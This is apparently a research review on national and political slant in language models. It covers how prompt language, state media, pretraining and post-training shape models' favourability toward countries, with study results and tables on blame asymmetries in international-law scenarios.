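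The researchers registered their plan in advance and asked GPT-3.5 questions about political leaders, institutions and systems in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which prompt had produced which answer, then chose the more favourable answer in each pair. For 70 prompts about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time on average. For 191 prompts about other subjects, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, so the result for China was not simply due to GPT-3.5 giving more favourable answers in Chinese on every subject.

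A second version of the audit covered more models and used a language model as the judge:

| Model | Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Each company's more capable model had the larger gap, so the problem didn't shrink as models improved. There was no clear pattern for questions about Britain or the United States, but several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese. Chinese patriotism wouldn't explain that. Text from Chinese state media might, because they often defend other authoritarian governments, though ordinary Chinese opinion about Russia might also explain part of it.

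Comparing a model's answers in two languages won't reveal a slant, even a heavy one, if it is the same in both. When the researchers compared GPT-4o with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1 gave the more favourable answer to 99 percent of the prompts about China, whether they asked in Chinese or in English.

The fifth study tested whether the gap appears with real users' questions. It drew 822 Chinese prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 similar questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the commercial models tested were again more favourable in Chinese than in English.

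This makes it unlikely that the researchers' own wording produced the result, but it reveals little about the cause, because every alternative explanation for the fourth study's result applies here too. From a hand-checked sample, the researchers estimated that only 1.7 percent of the Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a prompt about Chinese politics. In nearly half of the political prompts in the sample, users asked ChatGPT to write something, often an essay or a document for work, and in about 30 percent they asked for information or an opinion. A slanted essay may reach more readers than a slanted answer, because the user can share it without mentioning ChatGPT.

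### Press freedom in 37 countries

China could be a special case, so in the sixth study Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They chose 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Türkiye and Denmark, that are each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of the national language. This excludes languages like Spanish, in which no single government could control most of the text. They put about 134 questions per country to four models, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

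The less press freedom a country had, the more answers in its own language favoured it compared with answers in English. For countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly less favourable in the national language. A competitive press that publishes a lot of bad news about its own government could explain the less favourable answers.

The main result could reflect differences between countries other than press freedom. Turkmenistan, for example, is poorer than Denmark and has far less text in its language, so models may give vaguer and more polite answers in Turkmen. To test this, the researchers asked about the United States in all 37 languages and found no such relationship with press freedom, which counts against general politeness as the explanation. The main result also held with Spanish as the comparison language and with other measures of media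 freedom. With Chinese as the comparison language, it held for three of the four models.

These checks don't rule out national pride as an explanation. The judge had to decide which answer reflected more positively on the country, so praise for its people or its history could count as much as praise for its rulers. Some questions were even about opposition leaders. If national pride is stronger where the press is less free, it would produce a similar pattern without any state-scripted news.

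A more direct test would replace the press freedom score with the amount of state-controlled text in each language's training data. The WorldStateMedia dataset makes this possible for many countries. For example, state media supply similar shares of the pages in Turkmen and in Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, but only Turkmen has pages from outlets the state controls. India is in the lowest category for press freedom but has no state media in the dataset, so a lean toward the government in Hindi would have to come from private outlets or something else.

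### Newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in peer review, and by the time it appeared, companies had retired essentially every commercial model in it. Waight and colleagues therefore published a companion website with results for current models, including DeepSeek, Grok and newer versions of Claude.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports the same pattern with GPT-5.5, then ChatGPT's latest model, and 38 countries instead of 37. The less open a country's media, the more the answers in its language favoured those in power. Overall, the article concludes that "the findings hold steady".

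This matters because GPT-3.5 was weak by current standards, and its gap might have been a defect that developers had since fixed. But the same team produced the new results using largely the same design, so the results share its weaknesses. They make the correlation more convincing but don't show what causes it, and the causal evidence still comes from two small Llama models.

### Culture, translation and the judge

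Several things besides state media can make a model's answers depend on the language of the question. Culture is the hardest of these to separate from state media. A Chinese blogger who praises the country's railways may be repeating the government's message or giving a personal opinion. In the Llama experiment, even training on web pages with little or no overlap with state-coordinated articles made answers somewhat more favourable. Some of the gap between languages in commercial models therefore probably comes from text that no official wrote, although censorship may have removed the criticism that would have balanced it.

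The war in Ukraine provides a test on a much wider range of languages. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, wrote ten pairs of statements, one in each pair favouring Russia's case and the other Ukraine's. One pair, for example, blames the war on NATO's expansion or on Russian expansionism. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with each statement ten times in 112 languages, which produced 67,200 scores. The balance for a language is:

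balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

It runs from −100, complete agreement with Ukraine's side, to +100. Every language came out on Ukraine's side, but by different amounts:

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

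Chupilkin then gave each country the average score of its official languages and compared that score with the country's politics. Countries with more pro-Ukraine scores had given Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71 across 41 donors). Their people also had less favourable views of Russia (0.57 across 35 countries), and their governments supported Ukraine more often at the United Nations (0.38 across 183 countries).

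These results confirm that prompt language still matters in recent models, but the cause may be broader than state control. After Ukraine, the countries with the most pro-Ukrainian scores were Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland. Their governments don't script the news, so the models may have absorbed what people there freely write about Russia. Answers in Russian were only about three points more favourable to Russia than the average country's score of −47.9, although controlled outlets supply nearly all the state-media pages in Russian. If state media were the main influence, Russian would probably stand out more. Chupilkin considers information warfare a possible cause but didn't trace any narrative through training data.

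The models' weak grasp of some languages could also explain some of the differences. A model that barely understands Sango will rate opposing statements about equally, which moves the balance toward zero and makes the language look friendlier to Russia. This could have inflated the correlation with UN votes, because many of the African and Asian countries that abstained have languages with little text online. It is less likely to explain the correlation with aid, since most of the donors are wealthy countries whose languages the models handle well.

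Translation can also create a gap. The word for "autocracy" may sound harsher in one language than in another, and machine translation may soften an answer's criticism. Waight and colleagues reduced this risk by having the judge compare each pair twice, once in each language. For the 37-country study, they also left out languages that GPT-4o translated poorly. Neither step guarantees that the original questions had the same connotations across languages.

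Language models are not impartial judges of favourability either, as the errors of automated classifiers have shown. For the Chinese-English audit, three people labelled a sample of pairs, and the researchers used these labels to correct the judge's results, which hardly changed. They also had GPT-4o re-judge Claude's answers from the 37-country study, and its results were similar to those of the original judge, Claude 3 Opus. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since both models could share a bias about a country. Chupilkin's design needs no judge because the models give numerical ratings, so judging errors can't fully explain the differences between languages.

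### Live search

A chatbot that searches the web may give different answers in two languages simply because it finds different pages. In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher and Carley (2026) examined the sources that AI search systems cite. When people asked in a country's own language, 16.7 percent of the citations to that country's news outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0 percent when they asked in English.

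Russia and China account for most of this. Russian prompts produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as English prompts did, and Mandarin prompts produced 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state media. Relative to news site traffic in each country, however, the systems cited state media too little in Russia and too much in China. State-controlled outlets receive about 29 percent of the traffic to Russian news sites but only 22 percent of the citations in answers to Russian prompts. In China they receive 17 percent of the traffic and 23 percent of the citations.

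The difference between 16.7 and 6.0 percent is also less reliable than it looks. It comes from questions that users happened to ask, so the Russian prompts weren't translations of the English ones and may have covered different subjects. Carragher warns that statistical claims from this dataset are difficult to defend. A larger set of citations, drawn from answers to mainly English questions, showed no preference for state-controlled outlets.

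Live search probably didn't cause the gaps in the original audits by Waight and colleagues. Those audits used fixed versions of models that don't normally search unless a developer connects them to a search tool. But many people now use chatbots that do search. Running the same questions with search switched off would show how much of the gap remains.

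## Does the slant come from pretraining or from post-training?

Models show the clearest preferences between states after post-training, but that doesn't prove that post-training creates them. In the most direct test so far, the base models in six of seven families showed little preference between rival countries, while several of their post-trained versions clearly favored one side. But on domestic politics, most base models already have roughly the same lean as their training text. These findings can both be true if pretraining creates a lean that stays weak until post-training turns the model into an assistant.

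### The view that models inherit slant

Researchers long assumed that a model gets its slant from its corpus. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) provided much of the evidence in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued pretraining two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning collections of text from news outlets and Reddit. They then scored the models with the political compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social scale, each running from −10 to 10.

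Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. In the largest shift, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 (mildly conservative) to −3.03 (mildly liberal) on the social scale. Most shifts were much smaller. News articles moved RoBERTa's social score by an average of 0.64 points, and training for longer on more partisan text didn't push it to either extreme.

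RoBERTa and GPT-2 were not chatbots, so these experiments couldn't show how post-training affects a lean. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) gave an early sign that post-training matters for national differences. It compared nine open models' answers with international opinion surveys and found that post-training increased the models' agreement with American respondents relative to their agreement with respondents in Jordan, China and Nigeria. But agreement with Americans on social questions doesn't show that a model would take the United States' side in a dispute.

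### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested preferences between states directly. They compared the base and post-trained versions of seven open models, each from a different company. The test used 79 short scenarios in English, French and Chinese, on subjects such as border skirmishes, espionage and trade disputes. Each scenario had blanks for two countries, which they filled with all 28 pairs of eight countries.

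In one scenario, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles in every scenario. They also asked both which country acted more justifiably and which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should choose China for the first question and its opponent for the second, whereas a model that merely tends to choose the first country named, or the letter A, would give the same answer to both.

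The researchers didn't wait for a written answer. They read the probability that the model gave to each country's letter as the next token, and calculated a log-odds score:

score = ln P(China's letter) − ln P(the other country's letter)

Suppose a model chooses between two countries, Averland and Belmark, by answering with a letter. When Belmark shoots down Averland's plane, the model gives Averland's letter a probability of 80 percent and Belmark's 20 percent. When the roles are reversed, it gives Averland's letter 40 percent and Belmark's 60 percent. Averland's log-odds are ln(80/20) = 1.39 and ln(40/60) = −0.41, which average 0.49, or odds of about 1.6 to 1 in Averland's favour. The model mostly sides with whichever country lost the plane, but averaging the two versions removes that tendency and leaves its preference between the countries.

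The main results use the 31 scenarios in which the two opposite questions usually produced opposite scores. A looser rule that kept 75 scenarios gave results in the same direction. The table shows how much each model favoured China in English, with positive scores in China's favour:

| Model | Maker | Base model | Post-trained model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba (China) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
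| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu AI (China) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan (China) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI (China) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta (US) | about −0.2 | −0.96 | about −0.75 |
| Gemma 4 8B | Google (US) | about −0.25 | −1.01 | about −0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI (France) | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 |

Qwen changed most. Its base model's score of −0.15 corresponds to odds of 0.86 to 1 (e^−0.15) for choosing China, or a 46 percent probability, which is statistically indistinguishable from even. After post-training, its score of +2.91 corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1 (e^2.91), or a 95 percent probability. Bladon and Bent describe this in their abstract as an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 was the final level, and the odds rose by a factor of about 21 (e^3.06).

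The size of the preference is uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for the post-trained model runs from about 8:1 to about 43:1. But even 8:1 is a strong preference in scenarios that give both countries the same role in turn.

The preference also varied by opponent. Qwen's score was +4.39 when China faced Japan and +4.34 when it faced the United States, but only +0.78 against Indonesia. The preference was no stronger on politically charged subjects such as sovereignty and nuclear programmes than on routine ones such as trade.

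### How strong is the link to the maker's country?

Post-training moved six of the seven models toward their maker's side, taking that to mean China for the Chinese companies and the West for the others. The exception was Yi, which moved slightly against China. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, while Baichuan and GLM shifted toward it but finished close to neutral.

If each of the seven models were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would happen by chance in 16 of 128 cases (p = 0.125), so the split is weak evidence for a pattern. A second test that also considers the size of each shift gives a p-value of 0.032, but it still rests on seven models.

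One of those six shifts, GLM's, is hard to interpret. Its base model had much stronger country preferences than the other base models, and post-training reduced them. Bladon and Bent suspect that the published "base" model had already learned from assistant-style examples, so they excluded it from their claim that base models are near neutral, but they kept its shift in the count of six out of seven. Without GLM, the count is five out of six, and the p-value rises to about 0.22.

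Mistral's base model gave the letters A and B a combined probability of only 0.04 percent, so its score covers only a tiny part of what it might have written next. That leaves five base models with interpretable, roughly neutral scores.

"The maker's side" also describes some results only loosely, including Mistral's. The post-trained model disfavoured France, its maker's country, in English (−1.46) but slightly favoured it in French (+0.45). In French it was also much more willing to answer with a letter, so part of the difference may come from the way it answers.

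The result for Yi depends on how the scoring handles brackets. Yi often begins its answer with an opening bracket, as in "(A)", so a program that looks only for a bare letter misses most of its response. Before Bladon and Bent corrected for this, Yi appeared to move toward China. GLM almost always began with a new line, which could easily have been mistaken for a refusal to answer.

### How firm is Qwen's preference?

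Qwen's preference also appeared when the question was asked in three other ways, which suggests that it isn't just a reaction to one wording. It appeared with invented countries too. Of eight, Qwen was most favourable to the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong and least favourable to the English-sounding Bretherland. Qwen had no information about how these countries behaved, so the name alone was enough to affect its judgment.

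Bladon and Bent then instructed Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved. On the question of who acted more justifiably, the odds that it would choose China fell from 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1 (from +3.09 to +1.37 in log-odds). On the opposite question, the odds that it would blame China's opponent fell from 22 to 1 to about 7 to 1. On average, slightly more than half of the preference remained in log-odds. A user who asks Qwen for neutrality will therefore get a less slanted answer, but may mistake it for a neutral one.

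Bladon and Bent also asked each post-trained model for one or two sentences of reasoning before its choice, which made Qwen's preference for China much harder to see. Qwen's final choices split almost evenly between China and its opponents, because it tended to choose option B whichever country that was. The underlying probabilities still favoured China, but only by 2.3 to 1. GLM, which had looked neutral, scored −2.47 after reasoning, and Gemma's score fell from −1.01 to −4.65.

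The size of a model's slant therefore depends heavily on how researchers ask. Bladon and Bent ran the reasoning test only on post-trained models, so their comparison with base models uses only the test in which models choose a letter. They also left out Taiwan, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Tiananmen, because their scenarios had to make sense with the countries swapped. Chinese companies' models might differ more from Western ones on those subjects.

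### What the correlation of 0.88 measures

Ceron and colleagues found evidence that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They scored the political content of several corpora, then asked the models trained on them to respond to 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. One statement proposes free childcare for all parents at least three days a week. They collected 2,160 answers per statement by varying the wording and repeating each question.

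They grouped the statements into eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. For each issue, they scored the model's stance from −1 to +1 and compared it with the net stance index of its training data. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 means the two sets of stances follow the same pattern exactly.

That average combines seven pairs of a model and a dataset, and five of the pairs involve versions of Olmo 3:

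| Model version | Dataset | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base | Dolma 3 (pretraining) | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, base | Dolmino 3 (later pretraining) | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3, after example conversations | Example conversations | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, after answer comparisons | Answer comparisons | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, final | Answer comparisons | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
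| Falcon 2, base | RefinedWeb (pretraining) | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia, base | The Pile (pretraining) | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

Each correlation uses only eight points, one for each policy issue, so the intervals are wide. Still, two of the three base models clearly match their pretraining data, and later training raises Olmo 3's correlation only slightly. Pythia's result is inconclusive, partly because it gave many invalid answers.

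The correlations can't show which text gave a model its stances, because the datasets are so alike. The stances in the four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at an average of 0.96. If a model correlates at 0.92 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, the model must correlate with the second corpus at 0.77 or more, even if it wasn't trained on the second one. Olmo 3's post-training data also leans the same way as its pretraining data on every issue, so a model that matches one usually matches the other.

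*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) looked for a similar relationship in an earlier Olmo model, using issues from 32 US Supreme Court cases, and found no significant correlation with the post-training data. This is only weak evidence that post-training has no effect, because one of the two post-training datasets had relevant documents for only 15 cases and the other for 10.

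A nearly neutral base model's stances can also correlate highly with those in its training corpus. Suppose a corpus has stances of +0.8, −0.6 and +0.4 on three issues, and the model trained on it has stances of +0.08, −0.06 and +0.04. The correlation is exactly 1, although the model barely leans. Ceron and colleagues found weaker stances in base models, and Pythia had no statistically significant stance on four of the eight issues. The 0.88 correlation therefore describes which way models lean on different issues, while Bladon and Bent's scores describe how strongly they lean.

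### Which biases form at which stage?

Olmo 3 has public versions from each stage of training, so researchers can see when a bias appears. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) used these versions to study the tendency to repeat one answer when many would do. The researchers asked the model to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly. They asked each question 30 times directly, then put it into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation.

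They called a bias deep if the model's usual answer stayed the same when the situation changed, and shallow if it didn't. The model's preference for the monarch butterfly was deep, because it nearly always chose the monarch. Its habit of answering 42 when asked for a random number was shallow, because it rarely chose 42 in other settings.

Post-training made the model much more repetitive, but most of the added repetition depended on how the question was asked. Deep biases rose from 9.8 percent of questions in the base model to 12.6 percent in the final model, while shallow biases rose from 8.0 to 38.9 percent. The deepest biases were the most likely to match the base model's top answer, which they did 62 percent of the time.

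By this standard, Qwen's preference for China looks fairly deep because it survived new wordings and invented countries, yet Qwen's base model didn't show it. Vo and colleagues found the same combination in their study, where 38 percent of the deepest biases didn't match the base model's usual answer. However, their study tested choices such as picking a butterfly, which is very different from judging a military attack.

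Vo and colleagues conclude that deep biases are harder to remove than shallow ones, but their results show this more clearly for changes to the model's instructions than for further training. Changing the instructions removed 15 percent of the deep biases and 23 percent of the shallow ones. Further training on varied answers reduced shallow biases by more percentage points (10.3, compared with 4.5 for deep ones), but both fell by about the same proportion, roughly two fifths.

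Post-training data can give the same base model different opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two sets of example conversations and asked them about subjects such as immigration. Training on WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, made a small Llama model's answers about immigration much more neutral, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca made the same model more supportive of immigration.

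The next stage, training on comparisons between answers, changed these opinions very little. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in a pair usually expressed similar opinions, so the model learned little about which to prefer. When they created pairs with opposing opinions, this stage changed the model's opinions too.

The stage that matters can differ by trait. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options through the versions of Olmo 3.1. Training on example conversations had no visible effect, but the preference rose sharply when the model learned from pairs of chat answers. A related model went through the same stages, but its pairs compared the quality of reasoning, and it didn't acquire the preference. So the content of the training data seems to matter more than the training stage.

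### Can a neutral base model hide a lean?

A base model's neutral score could mean that it has no preference or that it doesn't understand what the test requires. Five of the base models with near-neutral scores put almost all their probability on the letters A and B. This shows they recognised the format, but a model choosing between A and B at random would do the same.

A simple control would be to ask the base models a factual question in the same format, such as which country's aircraft crossed the border. If they answered correctly, their neutral answers about who was justified would be stronger evidence that they don't favor a side. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their test may miss preferences that a base model has learned but doesn't express.

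There is good evidence that such preferences can exist. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 errors of judgment known from human psychology, such as accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. They trained each of two base models separately on its own post-training data and on the other's, and repeated each of the four combinations three times to allow for chance differences between training runs.

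Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same post-training data. On two of the biases, the base models scored close to zero, but post-training moved them in opposite directions. When the researchers swapped the post-training data, most of the models still moved in the same direction as before. A near-zero score before post-training therefore doesn't rule out a strong influence from pretraining. However, the groups of models overlapped considerably, and the two base models differed in design as well as in training text.

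Post-training can depend on a base model for its judgments. Developers often use a reward model, which scores possible answers so that the assistant can learn to produce better ones, and they usually build it from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models tended to favor words like "freedom", while the Gemma-based models favored words like "love". The difference appeared even when the models were trained on the same human ratings, and Christian and colleagues traced it to the base models. A slant toward a country could persist in the same way, but they didn't test that.

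Some traits do seem to come mostly from post-training. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied models that abandon a correct answer after a misleading hint. Four of five base models almost never did this. The researchers also used a base model's internal activity to predict which hints would later mislead its post-trained version. These predictions were only slightly better than predictions based on question difficulty alone.

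The same method would work for countries. A researcher could find the scenarios in which post-trained Qwen favours China most and least, give them to the base model, and see whether its internal activity already separates the two groups. A researcher could also start from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which identifies one internal feature in Qwen3 and another in DeepSeek-R1 that are linked to agreement with the Chinese government's positions. Finding either feature in the matching base model would suggest that it came from pretraining.

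A base model may also reflect earlier post-training. According to Gupta and colleagues, Alibaba used earlier post-trained Qwen models to filter Qwen 2.5's pretraining data and to write some of it. This could have given the base model an assistant's habits before its own post-training began, and it was the only base model in their study that often followed misleading hints. But any preference in the generated text could have carried over too, which makes the base model's neutral score on China more surprising.

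### Language, subject and size

The language of the test doesn't explain why Qwen's base model looks neutral. The experiment by Waight and colleagues suggests that an English test might miss a preference for China learned from Chinese text. But Bladon and Bent also tested the base models in Chinese, and Qwen's score rose by only 0.13, to almost exactly zero.

All seven base models became more favourable to China when the scenarios were in Chinese, by an average of 0.32 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4. This fits with Chinese text having given them a slight lean before post-training. The translations could also have caused the shift, because a language model wrote them in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. Only five of the seven post-trained models shifted toward China when the scenarios were in Chinese, and their average shift wasn't reliably larger than that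 of the base models.

The difference in subject matter may be more important. On domestic issues, all the corpora that Ceron and colleagues studied lean the same way, so a model is trained on a fairly consistent pattern. Text about two rival states is more likely to contain opposing accounts, each with its own vocabulary. A base model could learn both accounts and show no preference when a prompt resembles neither. Post-training would then teach it to answer in one voice, which might be closer to one country's account.

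That is only a hypothesis, because nobody has yet measured how the corpora behind these seven models describe the eight countries. Even if someone did, the comparison would have only eight data points, as few as Ceron and colleagues had with their eight policy issues.

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement between the two studies, since Bladon and Bent's models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and Ceron and colleagues' have 7 to 12 billion. But applying either result to the largest commercial models is risky, because the difference that Christian and colleagues found between Llama and Gemma generally grew with model size. A preference too weak to detect in a small base model might be visible in a large one.

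### Creating a preference or revealing one

Waight and colleagues' experiment is causal evidence that pretraining text can affect an assistant's opinions. They asked their questions only after post-training, so their results don't conflict with the neutral scores of Bladon and Bent's base models. Bhatia and colleagues' results are equally good evidence that different post-training data can give the same base model different opinions.

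Bladon and Bent's title, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, therefore goes further than their evidence. Their results rule out the simplest version of inheritance, in which a Chinese company's base model openly favours China and post-training leaves that preference unchanged, but they don't show whether Alibaba's post-training introduced the preference or strengthened something already there. Nor do they show that anyone intended it, since examples chosen to make a model helpful or polite could also change how it judges countries.

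The easiest next step would be to run the same scenarios on every public version of Olmo 3, as Bladon and Bent suggest. They have published their code and scenarios, and their original tests ran on a single consumer graphics card. The results would show whether a preference appears after training on example conversations, after training on answer comparisons, or after the final stage of training with rewards.

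A test of the slant's origin should include a measure that works equally well for base models and assistants. For example, researchers could give each version the opening of a news report and compare the probabilities of two endings that blame different countries. If the base model already favoured one ending, post-training would probably have revealed or strengthened a preference instead of creating it.

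Finding the stage still wouldn't fully separate the two explanations. For that, researchers would need to vary both kinds of training. They could take one open base model and give one copy extra news from Averland and another copy extra news from Belmark. They would then train each copy on two sets of example conversations, one from a company in each country, and repeat every combination several times. The scores might look like this, with positive numbers favouring Averland:

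| Extra pretraining text | Averland company's conversations | Belmark company's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Averland news | +3 | −1 |
| Belmark news | +1 | −3 |

In this invented result, changing the post-training conversations moves the score by 4 points and changing the pretraining news moves it by 2, so post-training has the larger effect. The two rows would be identical if post-training alone created the preference, and the two columns would be identical if post-training only revealed what the model had learned from the news.

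Olmo 3 is a practical choice for both experiments, but it comes from an American institute and was trained mostly on English text. A result for Olmo 3 might not explain Qwen's preference for China, which is the strongest case so far. Testing that would require Alibaba to release the versions of Qwen it saved between the base model and the finished assistant.

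## Do models judge threats, blame and crises differently by country?

Models treat countries differently, but the pattern depends on the question. When they assign blame, they tend to be harsher on Russia, and in some tests on China, than on Western states. Older models recommended force more often to the United States and Britain than to China or Russia. Researchers have rarely asked models directly how threatening a state is.

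### Blame, threat and advice

Suppose Averland's government asks a chatbot three questions after Belmark shoots down its plane. The first is about blame (was Belmark justified?), the second about threat (how likely is Belmark to fire on another Averland aircraft in the next six months?) and the third about advice (what should Averland do now?).

A model could hold Belmark fully responsible but predict no further attack because it attributes the shooting to a nervous commander's mistake. It could also excuse Belmark because of the nine flights, yet predict another shooting because the flights are continuing. Advice also depends on factors such as Averland's military strength and how much risk its government will accept. If two models both put the chance of another attack at 40 percent, one might still recommend an apology and the other an air strike.

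Jensen and Atalan's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* lists two separate risks. A model might misjudge an adversary's intent, or it might recommend coercion with too much confidence. A government that checked only its model's assessments could therefore miss reckless advice.

### Blame when the countries change places

Abboud and colleagues ran the most detailed test of blame. They wrote 61 short scenarios with help from researchers in international law, most of them about war crimes or crimes against humanity. In one, Russian forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill one suspected militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. Another version swaps the two countries' roles but keeps the year, the invented town and the numbers the same.

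For each scenario, a model had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity from 1 to 10, or argue the case for either the attacker or the victim. The prompt supplies all the facts, so equal treatment is a reasonable standard. The researchers used 32 pairs of countries. Sixteen were in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine or China and the United States. The other sixteen were controls, with eight real pairs that had no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and eight invented pairs.

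Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two answers in each pair and scored how much they differed in framing, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and responsibility. It scored each of the five from 0 to 3, so a pair could score at most 15. One extra hedge counted as 1. Stating that one country committed a crime but that the other "may" have done so counted as 2, and reaching different legal conclusions counted as 3.

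| Model | Conflict or tension | Controls | Gap | Conflict or tension, without rejected premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 2.95 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 2.83 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 4.52 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 3.75 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 4.87 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 3.11 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 3.27 |

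All seven models were less even-handed when the countries were in conflict or tension. The largest gap was 2.11 points, about one extra moderate difference in every pair of answers.

Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the gap between scores matters more than the scores themselves. To measure this baseline difference, the researchers reworded only the opening line of some prompts and left the countries in place. On the conflict and tension scenarios, the two answers still scored 2.54, compared with 3.78 when the countries were swapped, so about two thirds of the score had nothing to do with the countries. On the control scenarios, the scores were 2.25 with the reworded opening and 2.82 with the countries swapped. Swapping the countries therefore added 1.24 points on the conflict and tension scenarios and 0.57 on the control scenarios.

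Framing scores rose most between the controls and the contested pairs, by 0.31 points on average, followed by responsibility (0.25) and severity (0.24). Models also argued one side's case more fully than the other's, but they did this almost as much for invented countries.

These scores depend on Claude's judgment. On a random sample of 25 pairs, Claude agreed with two human annotators slightly less (weighted kappa of 0.69) than they agreed with each other (0.81). A second judge, GLM-4.7, scored the answers as more uneven overall but reached the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. The models' own severity ratings, a check that needs no judge, changed by an average of 0.37 points for contested pairs and 0.22 for controls when the countries were swapped. Both figures are small partly because most ratings were at or near 10.

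### Rejecting the story for one country only

Much of the unevenness in the two Qwen models came from rejecting a story's premise for only one of the two countries, for example by answering that the events never happened. Qwen3.5 122B did this in 22.3 percent of contested pairs, the larger Qwen in 14.2 percent, and no other model in more than 2.8 percent. Without these pairs, both Qwen models score much closer to their controls, and MiniMax has the largest remaining gap.

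Abboud and colleagues suggest that a model's world knowledge causes these rejections. If its training data records who invaded whom, the model may treat one version as plausible and try to correct the other. Two further experiments support this. When the prompt told the models to accept the stated facts, the two Qwen models' scores fell by 1.08 and 0.58 points. When the researchers moved the scenarios from the future to 2023, a year the training data covers, the larger Qwen's score rose by 1.19 points.

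A model that corrects only one version of a hypothetical case may have no preference for either country. But the effect on users is still unequal, since one gets a legal analysis and the other gets a correction. Developers could reduce the problem by training models to analyse hypothetical cases as written, though this wouldn't help if the model did prefer one country.

A model can also score low by refusing to answer for both countries, which is even-handed but gives neither user an analysis. GPT-OSS 120B had the lowest score on contested pairs, but it refused to answer 21.1 percent of the prompts, usually for both countries.

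The Qwen models were especially uneven about China. Their scores were 1.63 and 2.43 points higher for pairs that included China than for other contested pairs, compared with a difference of at most 0.55 for the other models. This fits Bladon and Bent's forced-choice results, in which an older Qwen model favoured China.

### Which countries come out better

The scores above measure how differently a model treats two countries, and don't show which one benefits. Abboud and colleagues therefore also had Claude name the country that came out better, and combined the answers of all seven models. They then repeated this for a smaller set of answers, first with the country names visible and then with the names hidden from Claude:

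| Country favoured over its rival | All answers | Smaller set, names visible | Smaller set, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea over North Korea | 89% | 84% | 65% |
| Israel over Iran | 89% | 87% | 64% |
| Ukraine over Russia | 86% | 82% | 72% |
| United States over China | 76% | 79% | 54% |
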